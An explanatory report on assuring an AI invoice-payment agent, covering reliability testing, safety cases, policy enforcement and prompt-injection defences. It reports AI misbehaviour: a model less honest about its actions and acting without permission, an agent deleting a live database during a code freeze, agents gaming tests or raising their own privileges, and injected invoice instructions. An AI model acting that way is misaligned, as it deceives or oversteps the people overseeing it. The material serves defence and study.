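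Aviation makes up for the limits of testing by also assessing how engineers built the software, using the DO-178C standard. A company that rents a language model can't assess how the vendor built it, so it lacks much of this additional evidence. But an invoice agent doesn't need to be as reliable as flight controls, and six days of error-free results would be useful evidence about ordinary mistakes.

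### How consistent are current agents?

An average success rate can obscure how much shorter an agent's tasks must be when a company needs more reliability. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, reports a 50% time horizon for each model, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. The 80% time horizon is the same measure at an 80% success rate. METR's first estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in December 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%.

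Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cut the length of manageable tasks to less than a tenth. Newer models can manage much longer tasks, so the gap between the 50% and 80% figures is now more informative than the figures themselves. For payments, a company would want a success rate far above 80%.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced another measure, pass^k, with τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. The older pass@k requires at least one success in *k* attempts, which suits a programmer who can pick the best of five drafts but not a company that pays each invoice once.

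Two agents can both succeed 90% of the time but have different pass^5 and pass@5 scores. If the first has a 90% chance on every task, its pass^5 is 59% and its pass@5 is 99.999%. If the second always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, both of its scores are 90%. The second agent is much easier to manage, because the company can find out which invoices it fails on and give those to a clerk. In the original tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. That model is long out of date, but the method is still useful.

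Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran a broader study of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and files. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

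They calculate consistency for each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, and then average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A task also scores 1 if the agent always fails, so the measure is useful only alongside a success rate.

Consistency was low for all 15 models, even though the researchers turned off output randomness where the models allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to do the same task. Most models handled tool failures well, but many were sensitive to how instructions were worded. A clerk who tidies the wording of the invoice agent's instructions could therefore change its error rate.

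The study also examined whether an agent's stated confidence is useful. Calibration, the match between confidence and actual success, has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures, improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. Discrimination matters more for deciding which invoices a clerk should check. If the agent reported 95% confidence for every invoice and got 95% of them right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores wouldn't help the clerk find the errors.

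Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of progress brought only small improvements in reliability. That fairly describes their overall score, but the score excludes safety, one of the areas that improved most. They had good reason to exclude it, since an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Progress was also moderate on the airline tasks, which are closer to office work, and almost absent on GAIA. Recent models broke fewer rules on the airline tasks, and their most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, the failure the invoice company fears. Another language model judged the violations, so these counts may contain errors.

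The study is more useful for comparing models than for approving one. The researchers excluded 24 of the 50 airline tasks because of errors such as wrong answers in the key, which left 26 tasks and, at five attempts each, 130 trials. Even with no failures, that many trials would rule out only failure rates above about 2.3%, and the true bound is looser because attempts at the same task are not independent. A company's own test set could easily contain as many errors as the original 50 tasks did, so someone should check the answers before anyone relies on the score.

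### Agents that check each other

A second agent might catch the first one's mistakes. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend redundant agents that validate each other's outputs. They suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well for actions with high stakes.

A second checking agent helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each agent misses 5% of wrong payments. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.25% (5% of 5%). If half of the payments that one misses also get past the other, together they miss 2.5%. With 125 wrong payments a year, one agent would let through about six a year, two with independent misses would let through about one every three years, and two that share half their misses would let through about three a year.

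In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, each working alone, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million inputs. Six never failed, and the rest were correct more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more often than independence would predict, and eight failed together on two inputs. Some inputs were harder to handle, so different programmers made mistakes on the same ones.

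Language models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on overlapping data with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of exam-style questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that guessed at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A company that buys its checker from a second supplier may therefore catch fewer errors than it expects.

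These figures don't directly give the chance that two agents miss the same wrong payment, since checking an invoice is a different task from answering an exam question. The invoice company could measure that chance by planting 400 known errors and giving them to both checkers. If each misses 20 and their misses are independent, they should have about one miss in common. Ten in common would mean that the second checker catches only half of the errors the first one misses.

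An attacker can also make several agents fail together, because instructions hidden in an invoice reach every agent that reads it. The company could show the second agent only the extracted fields and the purchase order, not the supplier's text. An ordinary program that compares the amount with the purchase order is often a better second check, because it can't follow instructions in an invoice and tends to fail for different reasons. The program still isn't fully independent of the agent, because both will accept a wrong invoice if the purchase order is wrong.

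### When test results stop applying

The rule of three assumes that the system stays the same and that the test cases resemble the ones it will handle in use. Neither assumption holds for long with an agent. If the supplier replaces the model on day 400 of a 600-day test, the 200,000 invoices already processed without error are evidence only about the old system.

A newer model can also be worse in ways that matter. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that, compared with GPT-6 Astra, the model was less honest with users about what it had done and more prone to press on with tasks without asking permission. Both faults would be serious in an invoice agent, and a customer who tested only whether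 the new model read invoices correctly might have missed them. The case also shows that testing can work, since OpenAI found the problem before release.

The company doesn't have to start over after each change. It can run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 invoices and have a clerk examine only those where the results differ. Checking 40 differences would take an hour or two. This comparison will reveal many new faults, but it will miss faults that both versions share and faults that appear only with invoices unlike these 3,000.

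Inputs can change even when the agent does not. The company might start buying from suppliers in a country where invoices put the day before the month. Al-Refai and colleagues describe how an automotive standard, ISO 21448, handles this problem. Engineers define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system should work. The system must detect when it has left those conditions and switch to something safe. For the invoice agent, the domain could be invoices in two languages, in euros, from suppliers with at least three earlier payments. Ordinary code could send everything else to a clerk.

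Agents may also behave differently under test than in use, as ASD's ACSC and its partners warn. Researchers call this problem evaluation awareness. It can arise without anything like a plan, because developers train models on many test-like tasks, and an invoice from "Test Supplier Ltd" with a bank account number full of zeros resembles those tasks more than real work. If a model can tell the two apart, 300,000 tests without a failure may be poor evidence of how it will handle a real payment.

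Even developers find it hard to rule out that a model has merely learned to game its tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies report results on various alignment benchmarks, which measure whether models behave as intended, but that outsiders can hardly tell whether training merely taught the models to game them. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds beyond which work cannot continue.

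Tests often miss failures simply because they are shorter or easier than the work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that the company put into limited internal use. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It then turned the failures into new tests, which it says led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. OpenAI now argues that tests should match the mix and length of tasks in deployment.

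For the invoice company, this probably matters more than evaluation awareness. A test that gives the agent one invoice at a time in a fresh session won't show how it behaves at the end of a day, when its memory contains notes on 499 others. The company should test full days with real invoices and compare the results with live records. If the agent put 8% of invoices on hold in testing but holds only 3% in use, the test was unrealistic in some way, even if nobody has yet found a wrong payment.

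### A safety case for the invoice agent

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases, which come from safety-critical industries, as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Unlike a test report, a safety case has to explain why the test results, together with the company's other safeguards, justify using the system.

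Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers begin a safety case by drawing a boundary around the parts of the world that count as the system, usually those the designer controls. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody addresses some risks the designer is responsible for. If it is too wide, the designer has to answer for things no one in the company can influence. Engineers also state the conditions of use and keep the safety argument up to date until the system is retired.

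The invoice company would put the agent, its instructions, the payment program and the clerks inside the boundary. The rented model is harder to place because the company depends on it but can't control how the supplier builds it. One solution is to include the specific model version and treat any change to it as a reason to reopen the case.

The main claim might be that the agent makes no more than one wrong payment in 100,000 and can't pay out more than €50,000 in a day. Five narrower claims would support it:

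| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can pay only accounts already on file | An audit of its credentials; attempts to pay other accounts, all of which fail | A stray credential that nobody listed |
| The agent can't pay out more than €50,000 a day | Tests of the payment program with one large payment, many small ones and simultaneous requests | Someone raises the limit |
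| The agent proposes a wrong payment less than once in 1,000 invoices | 3,000 new invoices in a row with no wrong proposal | A new model, new instructions or unfamiliar invoices |
| The payment program stops at least 99 in 100 wrong proposals | 300 planted errors, all of which it stops | Real errors that differ from the planted ones |
| Staff notice a serious fault within a working day | Drills in which a manager plants a fault without warning | Clerks move to other work |

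The third and fourth claims together support the figure in the main claim. If the agent proposes a wrong payment at most once in 1,000 invoices, and the payment program lets through at most one in 100 of those, then at most one in 100,000 invoices leads to a wrong payment. The company can test this with 3,000 invoices and 300 planted errors, instead of 300,000 clean invoices. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the company can be at least 90% confident in both.

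This shortcut depends on the program catching real errors as well as it catches planted ones. If it stopped only half of the agent's real errors, the rate of wrong payments could be as high as one in 2,000, or about 62 a year. That might happen if many of the real errors came from wrong purchase orders, which cause both the agent and the program to err. Butler and Finelli's objection applies too, although less strongly. The company can't prove that the agent and the program fail independently, but at these rates it can look for common causes and plant errors that involve them.

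The second and fifth claims limit the damage if the argument about error rates is wrong. A fault can cost at most €50,000 if staff stop it within a day, or €250,000 if they take a working week. Neither figure depends on how often the model errs, and engineers can check the payment limit by ordinary means. For an agent, the main advantage of a safety case over a test report is that the most important claim doesn't have to rest on the weakest evidence.

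Safety cases for agents need to cover adversarial use. According to Long, engineers usually leave it out and concentrate on harm from intended use. But an agent that reads emails from strangers will encounter thieves in its normal work. The claim about accounts on file still protects the company against a forged invoice if the file is correct, but the claim about one error in 1,000 does not, because a thief can send the same successful forgery 50 times.

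A safety case can also be written just to justify a decision that managers have already made. The column of possible failures helps prevent this, particularly if the person who fills it in has no stake in the launch date.

### OpenAI's call for safety cases

AI developers have begun to consider safety cases for their own work. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for the results of its attempts at tasks) on their most advanced models. OpenAI would like this documentation to be a full safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It concedes that it is difficult to make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each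 level of capability.

According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a member of another team must write a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the argument and independently estimates the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a discovery such as a new security flaw might invalidate the case, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect at once.

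The invoice company could copy most of this with little effort. A colleague from another department could write a two-page dissent in a day. The last rule is perhaps the most useful, because it sets a consequence for finding that an argument no longer holds.

However, the guidelines would not help a customer decide whether to trust an agent. The Indian Express notes that they cover only reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Such a review could address how a model behaves in general, but not what it could do with a particular company's supplier database.

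OpenAI has also brought in outsiders. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements that it signed on 16 November with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, whose assessments are meant to complement the safety cases. Apollo will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
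- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo plans to publish two reports describing its methods and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of an earlier promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

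Critics doubt that safety cases can yet do what OpenAI wants. Cotra observes that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, so talk of auditing them is premature. thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at harmful behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. Long argues that applying these methods to a highly capable AI system immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems.

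These objections are much weaker for an invoice agent with narrow permissions. Its developers can say where the system ends, what it may do and how much it could lose, and an auditor can check those statements. The objections become stronger as a company widens an agent's access, because more of the argument then depends on how the model will behave.

### Graded assurance

Al-Refai and colleagues propose graded assurance, which matches the required evidence to the consequences of failure, as aviation does. A full safety case would be excessive for an agent that sorts mail, for example. They would judge an agent by whether it stays within its limits, works dependably under stress, behaves in ways people can understand, leaves a record that shows who or what was responsible, and protects data against leaks and attacks. The evidence for safety may include hazard analysis, formal constraints,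 runtime monitors, fallback policies, or demonstrations that the agent stays within critical limits. They want developers to report measures such as policy adherence and goal drift directly, rather than infer them from how many tasks an agent completes.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also matches measures to the situations in which companies decide whether to release an agent. It recommends looking at what the agent did along the way, such as how often it broke a constraint, as well as at the final result. If an invoice agent tried to pay a forged invoice and the daily limit stopped it, the error would appear only in a record of its attempts, because no payment was made.

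Rabanser and colleagues would set stricter reliability requirements for agents with more autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but they consider it unacceptable if it acts alone. They also suggest that companies require minimum consistency and safety scores before moving an agent from a pilot to live use.

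These proposals could be combined with the criticality tiers from the invoice company's design review. The numbers below are only an illustration:

| Tier | Test evidence | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 clean trials | A list of permissions |
| Medium | 3,000 clean trials, with a comparison of versions after each change | Tested limits in ordinary software, and a safety case of a few pages |
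| High | The same, plus planted errors that share a cause with the agent's likely mistakes | A full safety case and a written dissent; a person takes the final action |

Beyond a few thousand trials, testing would take too long and the system would change in the meantime, so the number of trials doesn't keep rising by a factor of ten. Additional assurance has to come from limits and from the people who take the final action. More tests of the agent also won't remove a weakness in the high tier, where a clerk who approves hundreds of correct payments in a row may stop reading them.

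A grade should apply to one agent with one set of permissions in one company, because an agent's access differs from one company to the next. Suppliers will want to advertise a grade for their product, as manufacturers advertise a safety integrity level for a valve, but a valve does roughly the same job in every plant. A supplier's certificate could still save its customers some work if it specified the model version, the tasks and the number of trials, so that each customer could see how much of the evidence applied to its own use.

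## Which policy controls limit what an agent can do?

A policy control is a rule, enforced by software outside the model, that limits an agent's actions. The safety case for the invoice company's agent relies on such rules, including a daily limit in the payment program. An instruction in the prompt is weaker because the model may not follow it. For example, Replit's agent deleted a live database during a code freeze that existed only as text. ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives.

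More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among areas of AI security. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell security or oversight services, although the ranking came from the people they consulted.

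### One payment request

Suppose a packaging supplier emails a €3,200 invoice that matches a purchase order, and the agent sends the payment program a request to schedule the payment.

The payment program must first identify who is making the request. People often let agents use their personal logins, which NIST's *Back to the Future* calls a bad idea in all contexts. If an agent used a clerk's login, the records would show that the clerk made the payment, and the company couldn't withdraw the agent's access without locking out the clerk. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it. ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend keeping a register of agents and refusing any agent or key that isn't on it.

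Much of the technology for this already exists. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST, list standards that could apply:

| Standard | What it does | Possible use for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Give running programs cryptographic identities | Prove that a request comes from the invoice agent |
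| OpenID Connect | Passes on who has signed in and what they have agreed to | Show which clerk the agent is working for |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issue tokens that grant access | Let the agent schedule payments without a clerk's password |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across systems | Close all the agent's accounts when the company retires it |
| Next Generation Access Control | Bases decisions on attributes of users and resources | Apply different rules to new and established suppliers |
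| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connects agents to tools and data in a consistent way, with OAuth for access | Offer the agent the payment tool |

The concept paper contains more questions than answers. One question is how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need to take. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, and in October 2026 NIST published ten design tenets based partly on them. One tenet is to keep what an agent is permitted to do separate from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and the NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. NIST's work on agents is not binding regulation, as the law firm Pillsbury notes.

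The agent also needs a credential for the payment. A fixed API key would work, but anyone with a copy could use it, and these keys tend to give access to everything a service offers. The PocketOS agent found a token with similarly broad access in a file. A better credential would let the invoice agent schedule one payment of €3,200 to this supplier within the next five minutes, and only the payment program would accept it. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, can express permissions this specific. Another extension, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties a token to a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

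A token that expires after five minutes limits how long a thief can use it, but doesn't prevent the agent from making a mistake in that time. The payment program therefore sends the payment request to a policy decision point, which checks it against the company's rules and returns "allow", "deny" or "send for approval".

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a central policy decision point that checks every request. In one of their scenarios, an agent that sorts customer support tickets checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, uses the old permissions to reach sensitive account functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions on each request would have given the company a chance to refuse. If the decision point is offline, the system should hold payments, because otherwise an attacker could remove every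 limit by crashing the decision point.

The decision point checks the requested tool against an allow list, which includes `schedule_payment` but not `edit_supplier_record`. The list should also specify approved versions, because an update can change what a tool does, and it should identify each tool precisely, because attackers may publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones. An allow list gives little protection if it includes a command line, because the agent could use it to write its own payment request. The decision point then checks the amount, €3,200, which is below the company's limit of €5,000.

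These checks work only if the agent can't bypass them. If it can log in to the bank's website with a saved password, it can make a payment that never reaches the decision point. The company should run the agent in an isolated environment, such as a tightly controlled container, that can connect only to the mailbox, the company's records and the payment program. NIST suggests similar sandboxes for agents on employees' computers, where an agent with the user's account can otherwise do almost anything the user can.

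Isolating a machine may not be enough once an attacker controls the agent, because the agent may still act through connected services, as participants in a NIST workshop pointed out, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The security team would also have to revoke the agent's credentials, which is much easier if the agent has its own.

Finally, the decision point and the payment program record the request in a log that the agent cannot write to. A useful entry would include the agent's identity, the supplier, the amount, the version of the rule, the decision, and the day's total payments before and after the request. An agent that follows a thief's instructions then can't remove the evidence. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way. Actions are easier to log because the payment program receives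 the agent's requests directly. The agent's stated intent is more text from the model, and it may be false even if the log is tamper-proof.

### Separation of duties

Companies have long split the steps of a payment between employees so that one dishonest or careless person can't let a fraud through alone. For example, the employee who adds a supplier's bank account should not also approve payments to it. ASD's ACSC and its partners apply the same idea to agents, using roles with clear boundaries such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". The invoice company's design already denies the component that reads emails access to payment credentials. For the same reason, the component that schedules payments should never read emails.

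The reader and the payment component need separate credentials. If they share one login, an attacker who controls the reader can also make payments. The separation also fails if the payment component accepts any instruction from the reader, because the attacker then needs to control only the reader. This is another reason to restrict the reader's output to a few fixed fields.

An agent must not be able to change its own privileges, because every other limit would then depend on the agent choosing not to remove it. An agent might raise its own limits without malice. If its goal is to pay invoices on time and its payment limit blocks a valid invoice for €5,200, the most direct way to reach that goal is to raise the limit. NIST warns that even agents with strictly limited authorisation may exploit vulnerabilities or find forgotten credentials to gain more access.

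Few companies would deliberately give an agent a button to raise its own limit, but there are less obvious ways to do the same thing:

- A coding agent can edit the file that contains the policy rules.
- An agent can create a sub-agent with wider permissions than its own.
- An agent that administers user accounts can add itself to the finance group.
- An agent can approve its own request through a second account.

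The agencies would prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. They would allow an agent to delegate without approval only if each grant expires and the system records who granted what to whom. The invoice company should keep its policy rules in a repository that neither the agent nor its developers can change alone. If the developers could raise the limit without anyone else's review, someone under pressure to clear a backlog would eventually do it.

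### A payment rule in code

A company can write its rules as code, which the decision point runs on each request. This rule allows payments of up to €5,000 to suppliers whose bank details have not changed for 30 days, sends other payments for approval and denies edits to supplier records:

```
function decide(request):
    if request.tool == "edit_supplier_record":
        return DENY

    if request.tool == "schedule_payment":
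        supplier = supplier_database.find(request.supplier_number)
        if request.amount_in_euros <= 5000
           and supplier.days_since_bank_details_changed >= 30:
            return ALLOW
        return SEND_FOR_APPROVAL

    return DENY
```

The last line denies everything the rule doesn't mention. If a developer connects a new tool and forgets to tell anyone, the agent can't use it until somebody adds a rule. If the last line were `ALLOW`, the agent could use the tool immediately.

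The rule must look up the age of the bank details in the supplier database instead of taking it from the agent, because an agent that read a forged invoice might report that the details were two years old. The payment program must also send the money to the account in the database and ignore any account number in the request. The database should treat the creation of a supplier record as a change of bank details. Otherwise a supplier that a thief registered that morning might pass the rule, because nobody had ever changed its details.

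The ban on edits also covers suppliers' phone numbers, the gap the company found in its threat model. The drawback is that clerks now have to make even harmless corrections, such as updating a postcode.

Because the rule is ordinary code, an engineer can test it exactly. A payment of €5,000 should pass, but one of €5,000.01 should go to a clerk, as should any payment made 29 days after a change of bank details. A team can run hundreds of such tests in seconds whenever someone edits the rule. The tests remain valid when the model is replaced, although the new model may make the agent send different requests.

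### Repeated payments of €4,999

The rule has a serious gap because it checks each payment separately. If an agent schedules 100 payments of €4,999 to an established supplier, the rule returns `ALLOW` each time and the agent pays out €499,900. A thief who has learned the limit could exploit this with forged invoices. A fault in the agent could have the same effect, for example if an error message made it retry a payment that had already gone through.

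A lower limit would not solve the problem. At €500, the agent would have to make about 1,000 payments to lose the same amount, which software can do in minutes. The company needs cumulative limits as well:

```
        if request.amount_in_euros <= 5000
           and supplier.days_since_bank_details_changed >= 30
           and total_today() + request.amount_in_euros <= 50000
           and total_to(supplier, last_30_days) + request.amount_in_euros <= 10000:
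            reserve(request.amount_in_euros)
            return ALLOW
```

The daily limit of €50,000 would allow ten payments of €4,999 and send the eleventh to a clerk, so on its own it would still let a thief take €49,990 every day. The limit for each supplier would stop the thief at the third payment, after a loss of €9,998. The same limit for every supplier would be impractical, so the company might base each one on what the supplier usually bills in a month.

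A daily limit can also fail when requests arrive at the same time. Suppose an agent with a limit of €50,000 has already paid €45,000 today and sends two requests for €4,000 at once. If the decision point reads the total for both before it records either, each appears to bring the total to €49,000, so both pass and the agent pays €53,000. To prevent this, the decision point has to check the total and reserve the money in one uninterrupted step. The total must also cover every agent that can pay. Otherwise two agents with a limit of €50,000 each could pay €100,000 between them.

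### Security as a property of the path

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), of Volkswagen Digital Services and the truck maker Scania, argue in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* that an agent's security depends on the whole sequence of actions it takes, not just on its final result. By their definitions, an agent is capable of a task if at least one sequence of actions reaches the goal. It is reliably capable only if it can reach the goal by a sequence in which every action passes every check, including those on identity, data, tools, budget and approval.

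A policy can limit a series of actions as well as a single action. It can allow ten payments of €4,999 and block an identical eleventh because of the running total. The decision point still evaluates one action at a time, but it includes that total in the evaluation, so it can enforce such a limit only if the company records the relevant history. For example, a rule can't limit how many emails an agent sends to outsiders unless the company counts them.

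The algebra itself is a way to combine policies. Suppose the finance department and the security team each write one for the same agent. The combination follows simple rules:

- The agent may use only the tools that both policies allow (an intersection, *T*₁ ∩ *T*₂).
- Its budget is the smaller of the two, min(*B*₁, *B*₂).
- An action needs approval if either policy requires it.
- The log must contain everything that either policy asks for.

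Tripathi and colleagues prove from these rules that adding a policy can never give an agent more authority, because an intersection contains only what is in both sets and the smaller of two budgets can't exceed either one. The finance department can therefore add a rule without checking whether it loosens one of the security team's. They also prove that no less restrictive combination satisfies both policies.

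The same rules apply when one agent calls another, so the called agent can do only what both agents are permitted to do. Suppose an invoice agent can read invoices and schedule payments, and a reporting agent can read invoices and send emails. When the invoice agent calls the reporting agent, the reporting agent may only read invoices, so instructions hidden in an invoice can't make it email confidential prices to an attacker.

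This conflicts somewhat with separation of duties. An email-reading agent without payment tools could never have a payment agent make a payment, because no payment tool appears in both agents' tool sets. The company could let an ordinary program take the email reader's output and start the payment under the program's own authority. But the email reader's restrictions would then no longer carry over to the payment, so the program would have to check the data itself.

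Budgets need an extra rule when an agent starts several others at once. Suppose an agent has €20,000 left and starts four sub-agents. If each may spend up to what the parent has left, together they could spend €80,000. To prevent this, the amounts reserved for the parent and all its children must add up to no more than the parent's remaining budget:

*b*(parent) + *b*(child 1) + … + *b*(child *n*) ≤ *B*(remaining)

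Tripathi and colleagues write this rule for the cost of running agents, such as model calls, but it works equally well for payments.

The system was tested on 612 sequences containing 1,936 actions, 842 of which broke at least one policy. The comparison system used ordinary controls, namely user roles and a tool allow list.

| Measure | Roles and allow list | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions stopped or held | 67.1% | 94.8% |
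| Safe actions stopped or held | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Actions with a complete log entry | 71.9% | 98.6% |
| Median time for a decision | 38 ms | 71 ms |

The ordinary controls caught two-thirds of the unsafe actions, so a company that has neither should start there. The additional checks caught another 233, most likely including cases in which a user and a tool were each acceptable but the combination was not. The extra 33 milliseconds would not matter for an invoice, but the lost tasks might. If the invoice agent had the same drop of 3.8 percentage points, about 19 more invoices a day would go to clerks.

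"Stopped or held" covers more than denials. Of the 798 interventions, 619 were denials, 121 were requests for approval, and 58 were instructions to an agent to save its work before its budget ran out. If people approved some of the 121 unsafe actions without looking closely, those actions would still happen. The authors also designed the test themselves, including the workload and the definition of unsafe, and they acknowledge that it needs repeated runs and independently built test cases.

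The 44 unsafe actions that got through are instructive. The proofs assume that the decision point has correct facts, and Tripathi and colleagues separate the two sources of error:

P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(facts are wrong) + P(unsafe action allowed, given correct facts)

The algebra reduces only the second term, but the main causes of the misses were in the first, such as documents with the wrong label and tools with incomplete descriptions. The system did worst on attempts to escape the sandbox or reach the network, stopping or holding 34 of 43, because its classification of commands was incomplete. The invoice company could have the same problem if it moved its supplier records to a new database and the transfer gave every bank account an old date. The 30-day rule would then work as written and still let through payments to accounts that someone had changed the day before.

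### Tests against prompt injection

Other researchers have tested enforcement against instructions that an attacker hides in the data an agent reads. Many use AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in areas such as email, travel and banking that includes these attacks.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), splits the agent's work between two models and an interpreter. The first model writes a short program from the user's request alone and never sees the emails. The second reads the emails and extracts values such as an amount, but can't call tools. The interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call. An instruction hidden in an emailed invoice can't add a payment to the program, but it can still make the second model extract a false account number. The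 company therefore needs a policy that blocks the payment tool from using account numbers taken from emails. CaMeL completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Its models also had to process nearly three times as much text, which raises the running cost.

Progent is closer to the invoice company's decision point. *Progent: Programmable Privilege Control for LLM Agents* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each tool call, including details such as the recipient, against written rules, without changing the agent's design. The first version of the paper reports that the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo fell from 41.2% to 2.2%. A later version reports 0%, with the agent about as useful and fast as before.

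Wang, Poskitt and Sun (*AgentSpec*, 2025) tested rules that specify a triggering event, the conditions to check and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user. The rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and added only milliseconds of delay. The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules. For simulated robots, about 96% of the actions these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. A company could use a model to draft its rules, but someone who knows the work should check for hazards the draft misses.

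These results can't be used to rank the systems, because the tests differ in their tasks, their attacks and what they count as success. They are also from 2025, so the models are out of date, although the enforcement software matters more here. The most important limitation is that a benchmark's attacks are mostly fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can study a particular defence and adapt to it. Simple limits are the least vulnerable to such adaptation. A thief who knows about the €5,000 rule still can't get a larger payment through, but can send several invoices for €4,999, so the cumulative limit must be enforced too.

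The evidence favours enforcement outside the model for actions that a rule can describe. Prompt instructions are still useful for everything else, such as telling the agent to write politely to suppliers or to look for signs of a dispute. They may also reduce the number of bad requests that reach the decision point. However, the company should assume that the agent will sometimes ignore them, and should not rely on them to prevent unacceptable losses.

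### Algorithmic trading as a precedent

Stock markets had to limit fast, automated software long before AI agents existed. A 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the best-known failure, at the US trading firm Knight Capital. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders set off an old function on that server. The function split each order into many small ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight had moved the code that counted those shares years earlier, so the function kept sending orders.

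In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million. Like payments of €4,999, the small orders were ruinous in total even though none stood out individually. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no software connected that limit to the outgoing orders, so it relied on employees to notice the problem and act in less than an hour.

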